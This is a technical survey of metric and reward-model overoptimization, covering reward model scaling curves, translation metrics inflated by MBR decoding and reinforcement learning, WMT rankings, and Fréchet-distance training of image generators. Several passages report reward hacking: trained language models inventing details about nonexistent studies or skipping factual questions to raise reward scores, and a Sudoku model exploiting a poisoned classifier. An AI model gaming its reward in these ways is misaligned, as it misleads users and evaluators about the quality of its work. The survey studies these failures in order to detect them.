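$\alpha$ sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends downwards. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method. The gain peaks and then falls, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

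Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well founded. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near that point.

The simplest model cannot fully explain these curves, because independent normal errors could never make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the scores, present from the start, to selection for noise. They attribute most of the later decline to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping early, limiting how far the model moved without improving the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on the training settings.

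The gold model stands in for human judges and makes errors of its own. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The proxy's top choice among 100 answers was a tornado, which correctly got a low gold score of −0.34. But its top choice among 30,000 was a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between the gold score and what people want. Their proxy and gold models also had the same architecture and may have shared mistakes, in which case the measured gap between their scores is too small.

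### Later tests of the curves

Quality has also risen and then fallen under other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on written grading criteria for medical answers reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. The gold score then declined until step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

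The gold score does not always fall, however. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen and Llama language models against reward models built on the same two families. With an ordinary KL penalty, the gold score levelled off and hardly declined. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score had no counterpart in the gold score, so the surviving share was 34% to 59%. In one run, the unsupported part grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The surviving share therefore shrinks as training goes on, whereas in the simplest model it is constant.

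The behaviour that earned these scores depended on the reward model. Neither reward model checked facts, but the Qwen one gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies on 97% to 100% of test questions. Models trained on the Llama reward model learned to leave ordinary factual questions unanswered, 67% of them for one model and 98% for the other. The gold score in this experiment averaged the scores of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, so it may share some errors with the proxies. Judges from an unrelated model family agreed with it on about 86% of comparisons.

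Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the task as picking the best of many normally distributed options on the basis of $M$ pairwise comparisons. The gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

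where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. At first the KL term is the smaller one, which accounts for the initial rise with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. Under either formula, adding comparisons raises the gain slowly.

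All of these studies define quality by a model's score. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Written with $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as above, their formula for the gain in human-rated quality is

$$\text{gain} \approx A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{cov}(q,m)}{\text{sd}(m)}$$

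This has the same shape as the best-of-N curve, with $A$ in place of $\alpha$ and $B$ in place of $-\beta$, but here one can estimate both numbers from rated outputs before optimizing anything. In the simplest model, $B$ is zero. A negative $B$ means the gain starts to flatten as selection concentrates on high scores, so two metrics with the same correlation can have different curves.

Forecasts from 30% of the rated items predicted the gain on the other 70% better than forecasts that used $A$ alone. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a KL of 0.10, far below the 1.84 of best-of-16. They also simulated the optimization by giving more weight to existing items with high scores. When they trained a model, using a reward model for the scoring, the gain was about half the ideal figure at the same KL.

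### When optimizing a metric is harmless

An imperfect metric's errors determine how optimizing for it affects quality. When the metric is used to select among finished outputs, quality may improve throughout as selection gets stronger, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes these possibilities, drawing on the analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

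A metric's errors can distort the reported gain without harming the model. Best-of-N does no harm if the metric ranks each prompt's outputs in order of quality, even if the scores themselves are wrong. Independent errors with light tails are also fairly benign. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, quality keeps rising as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided quality has no upper limit. Training is worth doing in that case, but the score still exaggerates the improvement.

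The reported gain is accurate only if the metric's average error is the same before and after training. Wang and colleagues found that reward models rated outputs from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but that optimization did not increase this bias. The bias therefore cancels out when comparing a trained model with its own base model, but not when comparing models from different families. Training on the evaluation metric also does no harm when the metric is itself the goal. For example, a developer who wants smaller image files can train on file size and report file size.

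A more accurate metric reduces the problem. In the formulas, the surviving share approaches 100% as the error variance approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust. How accurate the metric must be depends on how hard one optimizes and on the kind of error. For errors with long tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more strictly than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rule of thumb for unfavourable errors, and normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection at the same correlation.

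High accuracy on existing outputs is not enough to make a metric a reliable reward. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to recognize valid Sudoku grids and used it as the reward for a model that completes them. They deliberately mislabelled 0.05% of the classifier's training examples as valid, all of them invalid grids ending in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test set, but it accepted all of 1,000 other invalid grids ending in 7.

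After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) similarly shows in theory that a proxy that gives even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead an optimizer to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

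The Sudoku model did so badly because it made a rare kind of error common. A test set of ordinary grids could not have given much warning, since almost none of them contained that error. Checking a few dozen of the trained model's own grids by hand would have exposed it at once.

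## Checking machine translation with a second automated metric

Translation researchers have trained models on their evaluation metrics for about a decade, and an annual competition provides human ratings to compare the results with. This makes translation a good field for testing whether a second automated metric can detect an inflated gain.

### Two early experiments with human raters

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which describes the company's first neural translation system, makes such a comparison. The researchers trained the system to predict human translations word by word, then refined it with reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a similar metric, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference translation. It divides this count by the total number of one-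 to four-word sequences in the output, and separately by the total in the reference, and keeps the smaller result. The researchers stopped refining the system when BLEU no longer improved on a development set.

Refinement raised BLEU by about one point for a single English-to-French model and lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 for English to German. The researchers ran the human evaluation on English to French, with eight models combined into one system. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

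| Translation into French | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

The researchers offered three possible explanations: 500 sentences were too few, the BLEU gain was too small for raters to notice, or BLEU did not match what raters value. A rough calculation can test the first two. The first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based one, and its human score was 0.59 points higher. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have added 0.14 to the human score. If the difference between the two neural systems' scores varied by about one point from sentence to sentence, the standard error would be 0.045, and a rise of 0.14 would probably have been visible. However, the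 rate is uncertain because BLEU is unreliable for comparing systems that work in different ways. Google considered the result doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

A year later, a summarization experiment found clear harm. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarize news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. If the sampled summary scored higher, training made it more likely. A third version of the model combined this reward with ordinary next-word prediction.

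Paulus and colleagues then picked 100 test articles at random. Five raters saw each article with the human-written summary and the models' summaries, without knowing which was which. They rated every summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-L (reward) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
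| Next-word prediction | 35.49 | 38.30 | 14.81 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 39.08 | 41.16 | 15.75 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 36.90 | 39.87 | 15.82 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward tended to end its summaries in fragments. One summary of a Formula One race ended with "In 11 races", "The race" and a string of full stops. It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the model trained on next-word prediction scored 41.6.

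ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 were held-out metrics in this experiment, and both rose even though readers found the text much worse. Using them to check the ROUGE-L gain would have wrongly confirmed an improvement. The combined version gained only 1.4 points of ROUGE-L but was better on both human ratings, so training on a metric can help when another objective keeps the text fluent.

### Direct and indirect interference

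By the 2020s, translation researchers had largely moved from metrics that count shared words, such as BLEU, to neural metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings. Neural metrics agree with people much better than BLEU does, and developers soon used them for training and selection too. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* examines how this affects evaluation. José Pombal and three colleagues wrote it at Unbabel, which helped develop COMET, one of the most widely used neural metrics.

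A metric $M$ normally computes a score from a source text $x$, the model's translation $h(x)$ and a human reference translation $r$. Under metric interference, a metric $M'$ has already influenced the translation:

$$\hat{q} = M(x,\ h(x; M'),\ r)$$

$M'$ can be $M$ itself or a metric that correlates with $M$ for reasons other than translation quality. Interference is direct when $M'$ is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect when it changes the model's weights through the training data or the reward. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more and ran one experiment on each kind.

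They scored all the results with nine metrics on 2023 test sets for English–German and English–Chinese in both directions. BLEU and chrF are lexical metrics, which count shared words or characters. The other seven are neural. COMET and BLEURT compare the translation with a reference, while CometKiwi compares it only with the source text. xCOMET and MetricX each have one version that uses a reference and one that doesn't.

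### Filtering training data with a metric

To study indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model, each on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the other three used the examples scored highest by CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, respectively. The three metrics' selections hardly overlapped, so the metrics were rewarding different properties.

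For English to Chinese, filtering improved 25 of the 27 scores, including BLEU in all three cases. CometKiwi filtering, for example, raised BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16 and COMET from 76.78 to 79.28. Since lexical and neural metrics fail in different ways, gains on both are fairly good evidence that the translations improved. Choosing the best filter was harder, because the highest score on each metric went to the model trained on data selected by that metric.

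That last pattern largely disappeared in the other three directions, where CometKiwi filtering usually did best even by xCOMET and MetricX. Filtering by xCOMET made most scores worse in both German directions. From English to German, it raised the xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0 but lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. From German to English, it slightly lowered even xCOMET's own reference-free score. A filter can evidently pick bad training data, and a metric from another family is then likely to detect the drop in translation quality.

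### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

For direct interference, Pombal and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, a method for choosing one translation from many. It works as follows:

1. The model draws a pool $C$ of different translations of the same text.
2. Each translation in turn becomes the candidate, and the others serve as stand-ins for the missing human reference.
3. The metric scores the candidate against every stand-in.
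4. The program averages these scores and returns the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the choice is

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(x, y, y')$$

The "risk" is the expected loss from not knowing the right reference. A translation that the metric rates as similar to most of the others is unlikely to contain an error that appears in only one of them. Best-of-N with a reference-free metric is similar but scores each candidate on its own.

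The translation model was Tower-v2 with 7 billion parameters, another Unbabel product. It drew 20 candidates per text. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest next word at every step and uses no metric. These are the results for English to Chinese, where the effects were strongest (lower is better for MetricX):

| Decoding | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
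| Greedy | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 | 1.43 |

MBR with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. Under a published conversion, a gain of that size would mean people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues think interference makes this an overestimate. xCOMET and MetricX also showed an improvement, but BLEURT showed a decline, and the lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF, fell by about four points each. A developer who checked the result with a second metric could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on the metric. In the other three directions, all the neural metrics showed an improvement,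 but the lexical metrics still fell.

The drop in lexical scores does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) deliberately leaves out BLEU and chrF, which have matched human judgement poorly for years and are especially misleading when the systems differ in kind. The table doesn't show whether COMET overrated the translations it was used to choose, BLEU penalized good paraphrases, or both.

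Language models used as judges had the same weakness. Pombal and colleagues decoded Chinese-to-English translations with two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Using Prometheus 2 for MBR raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Decoding with InstructScore also raised its own score and lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge's score rose slightly when the other was used for decoding, so neither would have been a good check on the other.

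### How the distortion spreads

Averages over a test set hide part of the problem, so Pombal and colleagues also compared the scores of single translations. As an example of an ordinary improvement, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion version and kept greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When they instead kept the small model and switched to MBR with COMET, the two scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of the texts, and for roughly a third, COMET went up while chrF went down.

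The relation between chrF and COMET had also shifted. Translations whose chrF had not changed gained almost two COMET points on average. MBR with BLEURT produced a similar but weaker shift, although it did not use COMET to select translations. COMET's average fell slightly in that run, but by less than the fall in chrF would normally imply. COMET and BLEURT have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same text, partly because they share some errors. As in the quality-plus-error model, a held-out metric whose errors are partly shared still overstates the gain.

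Pombal and colleagues used human ratings from the 2024 competition to test whether COMET's scores had also diverged from human judgment. They compared Tower-v2 with COMET decoding against four systems that had not used COMET, then did the same for GPT-4, which raters had ranked best for English to Chinese. For the same difference in human score, COMET gave Tower-v2 a larger advantage than it gave GPT-4. This supports the idea that interference inflated Tower-v2's score, but the two systems differ in much more than decoding. Having people rate Tower-v2 with and without COMET decoding would have been a cleaner test.

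Their published scores allow another rough check. With greedy decoding, going from the 7-billion to the 70-billion model raised COMET by 0.10 and xCOMET by 0.46. Using MBR with COMET on the small model raised COMET by 1.16 and xCOMET by 0.68. The decoding method therefore improved xCOMET about one and a half times as much as the larger model did, but improved COMET almost twelve times as much. The exact ratio for COMET means little because 0.10 is so small, but such a wide gap between the two metrics suggests that the COMET score no longer tracks the others.

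### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues built a correction on the same idea. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what COMET would normally have given a translation, judging by its scores on other metrics. It needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score each one with COMET and with several other metrics. The main version uses chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
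3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the new translations with the other metrics only, and let the regression model predict COMET.
5. Average the predictions for each system and rank the systems by the result.

If a translation has an unusually high COMET score but ordinary scores on the other metrics, the predicted COMET score will be lower than the actual one. The prediction still includes any improvement that appears in all the metrics.

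The test used 11 language pairs from the 2024 competition and compared only Tower-v2, which had used MBR with COMET, with other systems. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, this is 1 minus the difference between two p-values for whether A beats B, one calculated from the human ratings and the other from the metric. AutoRank, also in the table, is the competition's method of averaging several metrics.

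| Method | All comparisons | Comparisons with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| AutoRank | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction barely improved on COMET. Before rounding, its advantage was 0.0001 over all comparisons and 0.007 when Tower-v2 was compared only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.60 for English to Japanese but fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for English to Ukrainian.

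Uncorrected COMET did as well as its usual replacements, and this may be the more useful finding. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX alone would not have made the ranking of Tower-v2 more accurate.

MINTADJUST did better, with an accuracy of 0.866, when its inputs were only reference-based metrics and its training data came from all the other systems. AutoRank also improved with those inputs, to 0.834, so part of the benefit came from choosing better metrics. Pombal and colleagues could identify the best combination only by using human ratings, which a developer who needs the correction usually doesn't have. With only lexical inputs, accuracy fell to between 0.60 and 0.65.

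The method also cannot remove inflation that the other metrics share, and MBR with COMET raised most of the other metrics too. Using it requires knowing which metric interfered and having translations from a system that did not use that metric. Pombal and colleagues tested the correction on only one system and one interfering metric, so it is unclear how useful it would be for models trained with a metric as the reward.

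### Human raters often preferred the selected translations

Metric-guided decoding can still improve translations, even when the metric overstates the gain. Pombal and colleagues themselves cite several earlier studies in which people preferred its output to greedy or ordinary sampled translations.

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) took this problem into account in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They had five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, generate up to 1,024 translations of each text, and used the 2022 version of CometKiwi to pick one. They evaluated the chosen translations with BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) and four neural metrics, but never with CometKiwi. Two of the neural metrics, COMET and xCOMET, are closely related to CometKiwi, so the six metrics give weaker confirmation than their number suggests.

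The more valuable check was a human evaluation of English-to-Japanese translations. Four bilingual annotators marked the errors in 50 text segments per model and gave each translation a score out of 100.

| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
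| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. With only 50 segments, small differences are unreliable, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single translations scored below the 3-billion-parameter model's. But selection improved the scores of all five models, and the gains for the smaller ones are too large to dismiss as noise. Selection helped most where a model's single translations were poor.

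BLEU and chrF++ did not reflect much of this. Their scores across the well-resourced languages peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, and no small model overtook a larger one on either metric. But the annotators scored the 14-billion-parameter model's selected translations about as high as single translations from the 72-billion-parameter model. This is the best evidence here that lexical scores can fall after metric-guided selection without the translations getting worse.

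In Icelandic, the drop in BLEU and chrF++ reflected a real problem. The smaller models wrote Icelandic badly and often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, every neural metric rose, including those that compare the translation with a reference. BLEU and chrF++ fell for all but the largest model, because mixed-in Chinese does not match an Icelandic reference. Ignoring BLEU because of the Japanese results would have led to the wrong conclusion here. When neural metrics disagree with BLEU and chrF++, a bilingual reader has to look at the translations.

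Tan and colleagues also compared selection with training. They reproduced a published method that uses a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward in reinforcement learning, and tested it on English to Chinese:

| 3-billion model | BLEU | chrF++ | ReMedy | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one translation | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | −3.50 | 70.94 |
| Untrained, best of 8 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 65.25 | −2.84 | 74.72 |
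| Trained on CometKiwi | 22.9 | 20.3 | 60.61 | −3.97 | 69.79 |
| Trained on CometKiwi and BLEU | 34.3 | 28.1 | 61.95 | −3.50 | 71.98 |

ReMedy is another neural metric, and higher is better in every column. The model trained on CometKiwi alone scored lower than the untrained model on all five metrics. Using a smaller CometKiwi to choose among eight translations improved all five. Adding BLEU to the reward recovered most of the loss from training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on CometKiwi lost BLEU but gained on all three neural metrics, so the harm from training depends on the model.

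These results cast some doubt on the idea that direct interference is more serious. Reinforcement learning is indirect by the definition above, but unlike selection, it can produce outputs the base model would almost never write. Filtering seemed mild in Pombal and colleagues' experiment partly because the model still learned from existing translations. Tan and colleagues used their own reproduction of the model in their comparison because the original was not public, and other training choices might have done less harm.

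Better selectors may also increase the real part of the gain. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports a "contrastive reranking" method that correlates much better with human judgement than standard metric-guided decoding.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

The largest comparison of automatic and human scores comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where companies and universities submit systems for the same test texts. The organizers first publish an automatic ranking, then replace it with a human one months later. In 2024, they warned that systems that had used COMET or MetricX would get "artificially higher scores". Tower-v2 with COMET decoding came first in every language pair of that year's automatic ranking but not in the human one. The automatic ranking averaged MetricX and CometKiwi, so leaving out COMET did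 not solve the problem.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar warning about systems that use reranking. The organizers also broadened AutoRank to five scores, which for most languages came from xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language-model judges that used a prompt called GEMBA. The judges were meant to reduce the bias towards reranked systems.

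Tencent's system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first in all but one language pair. According to the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), the reward for Tencent's translation models combined a larger version of xCOMET, scores from the language model DeepSeek-V3 with prompts adapted from GEMBA, and a terminology check. Three of AutoRank's five components therefore closely resembled parts of the reward, and CometKiwi comes from the same developers as xCOMET.

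*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. In most pairs, annotators marked errors and gave scores out of 100. Raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of 16 pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in 15 of those pairs, but the human ratings showed that it could have been the best in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. A rank range in the table covers places that the ratings could not separate, and the ranking also includes human translators.

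| English into | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human rank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the reward may explain the difference, and they saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. The overlap between the reward and the evaluation metrics makes this plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and several systems besides Shy-hunyuan-MT that AutoRank placed near the top also got human scores below 4. For Maasai, AutoRank used only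 chrF++, which was not part of the reward, and still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while raters placed it sixth. Some of the gap therefore comes from faults that the metrics do not detect in any system.

The human ranking doesn't show that Tencent's training failed, either. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the category for smaller, openly released models, placing first in 10 language pairs. But WMT didn't evaluate a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT from before reinforcement learning, so its results can show that a score is too high relative to a competitor's, but not how much of the gain from training holds up under human evaluation.

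Human scores are also noisy. Kocmi and colleagues found that annotators' scores on texts they had all rated correlated at 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. A difference of a few tenths of a point is not meaningful at that level of agreement. AutoRank also helped determine which systems people rated, about 18 per language pair, so people might never have rated a good system with low automatic scores.

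The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new reward for Tencent's next model, in which a language model grades accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately and combines the grades. This reduces the overlap with xCOMET, but not necessarily with language-model judges like those in AutoRank. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish a preliminary automatic ranking and that people would rate all systems except obviously broken ones, though it might leave out the weakest if there were too many.

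## Checking image generators trained on Fréchet distance in other feature spaces

For almost a decade, researchers have ranked image generators by a single automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, whereas COMET and GenEval score one output at a time. A lower FID is better.

### How the distance works

The first step is to pass every image through a feature extractor, a trained network that turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The possible lists make up the network's feature space, in which images that the network treats as similar lie close together. The Fréchet distance between the real images $r$ and the generated images $g$ is

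$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ hold the average of each feature, so the first term measures how far apart the centres of the two collections are. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the second term would be the squared difference between the two standard deviations. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes the whole expression as a transport cost. If a normal distribution is fitted to each collection, this cost is the average squared distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

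FID is the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in the feature space of Inception, a 2015 network that classifies photographs into ImageNet categories. FID compares only the means and covariances of Inception's 2,048 features, so a fault that changes neither has no effect on it. FID may also change a lot when the images change in ways nobody can see. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) shows that matching the generated images' mix of ImageNet categories to that of the real images lowers FID without a clear gain in quality. The Fréchet distance in CLIP's feature space fell much less.

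Fréchet distance also depends on the choice of real images. Lee and Kim gave the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 more sampling steps, which raised its ImageReward score but worsened its FID against photographs from COCO. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from one direction in feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The images had drifted away from COCO's typical composition, which does not mean that they looked worse.

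### Training on the distance

Every term in the formula changes smoothly with the images, so in principle a developer can use the distance as a loss. The obstacle was sample size. Inception's covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, and researchers usually generate 50,000 images to estimate it. Calculating how all 50,000 should change at every training step would take far too much computation.

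Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by separating the images that determine the distance from the images that training corrects. Their method, FD-loss, works as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and Inception extracts their features.
2. The program adds these features to a record of earlier ones. The record is either a queue of recent features or a running average of the statistics.
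3. The program calculates the distance between the whole record and the real images.
4. It works out how changing the current 1,024 images would reduce the distance, and adjusts the generator accordingly. The earlier features count as constants.

Yang and colleagues tested this on pMF-B, a published generator that makes an image in one step, while most generators need dozens. Using only the current batch worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89, and running averages to 0.81. The larger pMF-H reached 0.72.

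### Scoring better than real photographs

Researchers calculate FID for ImageNet against the photographs in its training set. Yang and colleagues scored the 50,000 real photographs in the validation set the same way and got 1.68. No generator can make pictures more realistic than photographs, so the 1.68 reflects incidental differences between two sets of real images. A generator with an FID of 0.72 has matched the training set's averages and covariances more closely than other real photographs do. A program that copied the training set would score zero, so a drop in FID below 1.68 is no evidence that the images look better.

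Several generators had already passed that point before FD-loss existed, including one with an FID of 1.01, though people could still tell their images from real ones.

FID can still be a useful training signal when it is far above 1.68. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in reinforcement learning on SiT, a generator that started with an FID of 8.30. They replaced 50 images in a set of 5,000 generated ones and rewarded the new images according to the FID of the altered set. FID fell by 30%, to 5.77. The Fréchet distance in the feature space of DINOv2, a newer network that learned from images without labels, fell by 28%, although training had not used this distance.

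DINOv2 is a sensible feature space for a second check. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that, in a large benchmark, DINOv2 features agreed best with people's ability to tell real images from generated ones. That benchmark is *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023). On its small images of everyday objects, people made errors 39% of the time with the generator StyleGAN2-ada, whose DINOv2 distance was 306, and 9% of the time with ResFlow, whose distance was 1,301. But these generators had not trained on DINOv2 distances, so the agreement may not hold for a generator that has.

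### The average ratio over six feature spaces

Yang and colleagues proposed a score that uses six feature spaces instead of one. Raw distances differ enormously between spaces, so they divide each by the distance that real validation photographs get in the same space:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{FD(generated images, training set)}}{\text{FD(validation images, training set)}}$$

Each ratio divides the generator's Fréchet distance by the distance for real validation photographs, so the photographs themselves score exactly 1. For one version of pMF-H, the DINOv2 distance was 24.69, against 14.19 for the validation photographs, which gives a ratio of 1.74. The final score is the plain average of the six ratios.

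This version of pMF-H was trained on three of the six spaces at once: Inception, MAE (a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained on images and their captions).

| Feature space | Used in training | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 1.37 | 0.46 |
| MAE | Yes | 6.25 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 15.33 | 2.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | No | 1.15 | 0.57 |
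| DINOv2 | No | 5.43 | 1.74 |
| CLIP | No | 11.68 | 5.77 |
| Average of six | | 6.87 | 1.89 |

The average still shows a gap between generated and real images that FID does not. But about two thirds of the average's improvement came from the three spaces used in training. Three of the final ratios are also below 1, where a lower ratio is no longer evidence of quality. They offset the high ratio for CLIP, and counting each of them as 1 would raise the average from 1.89 to 2.16.

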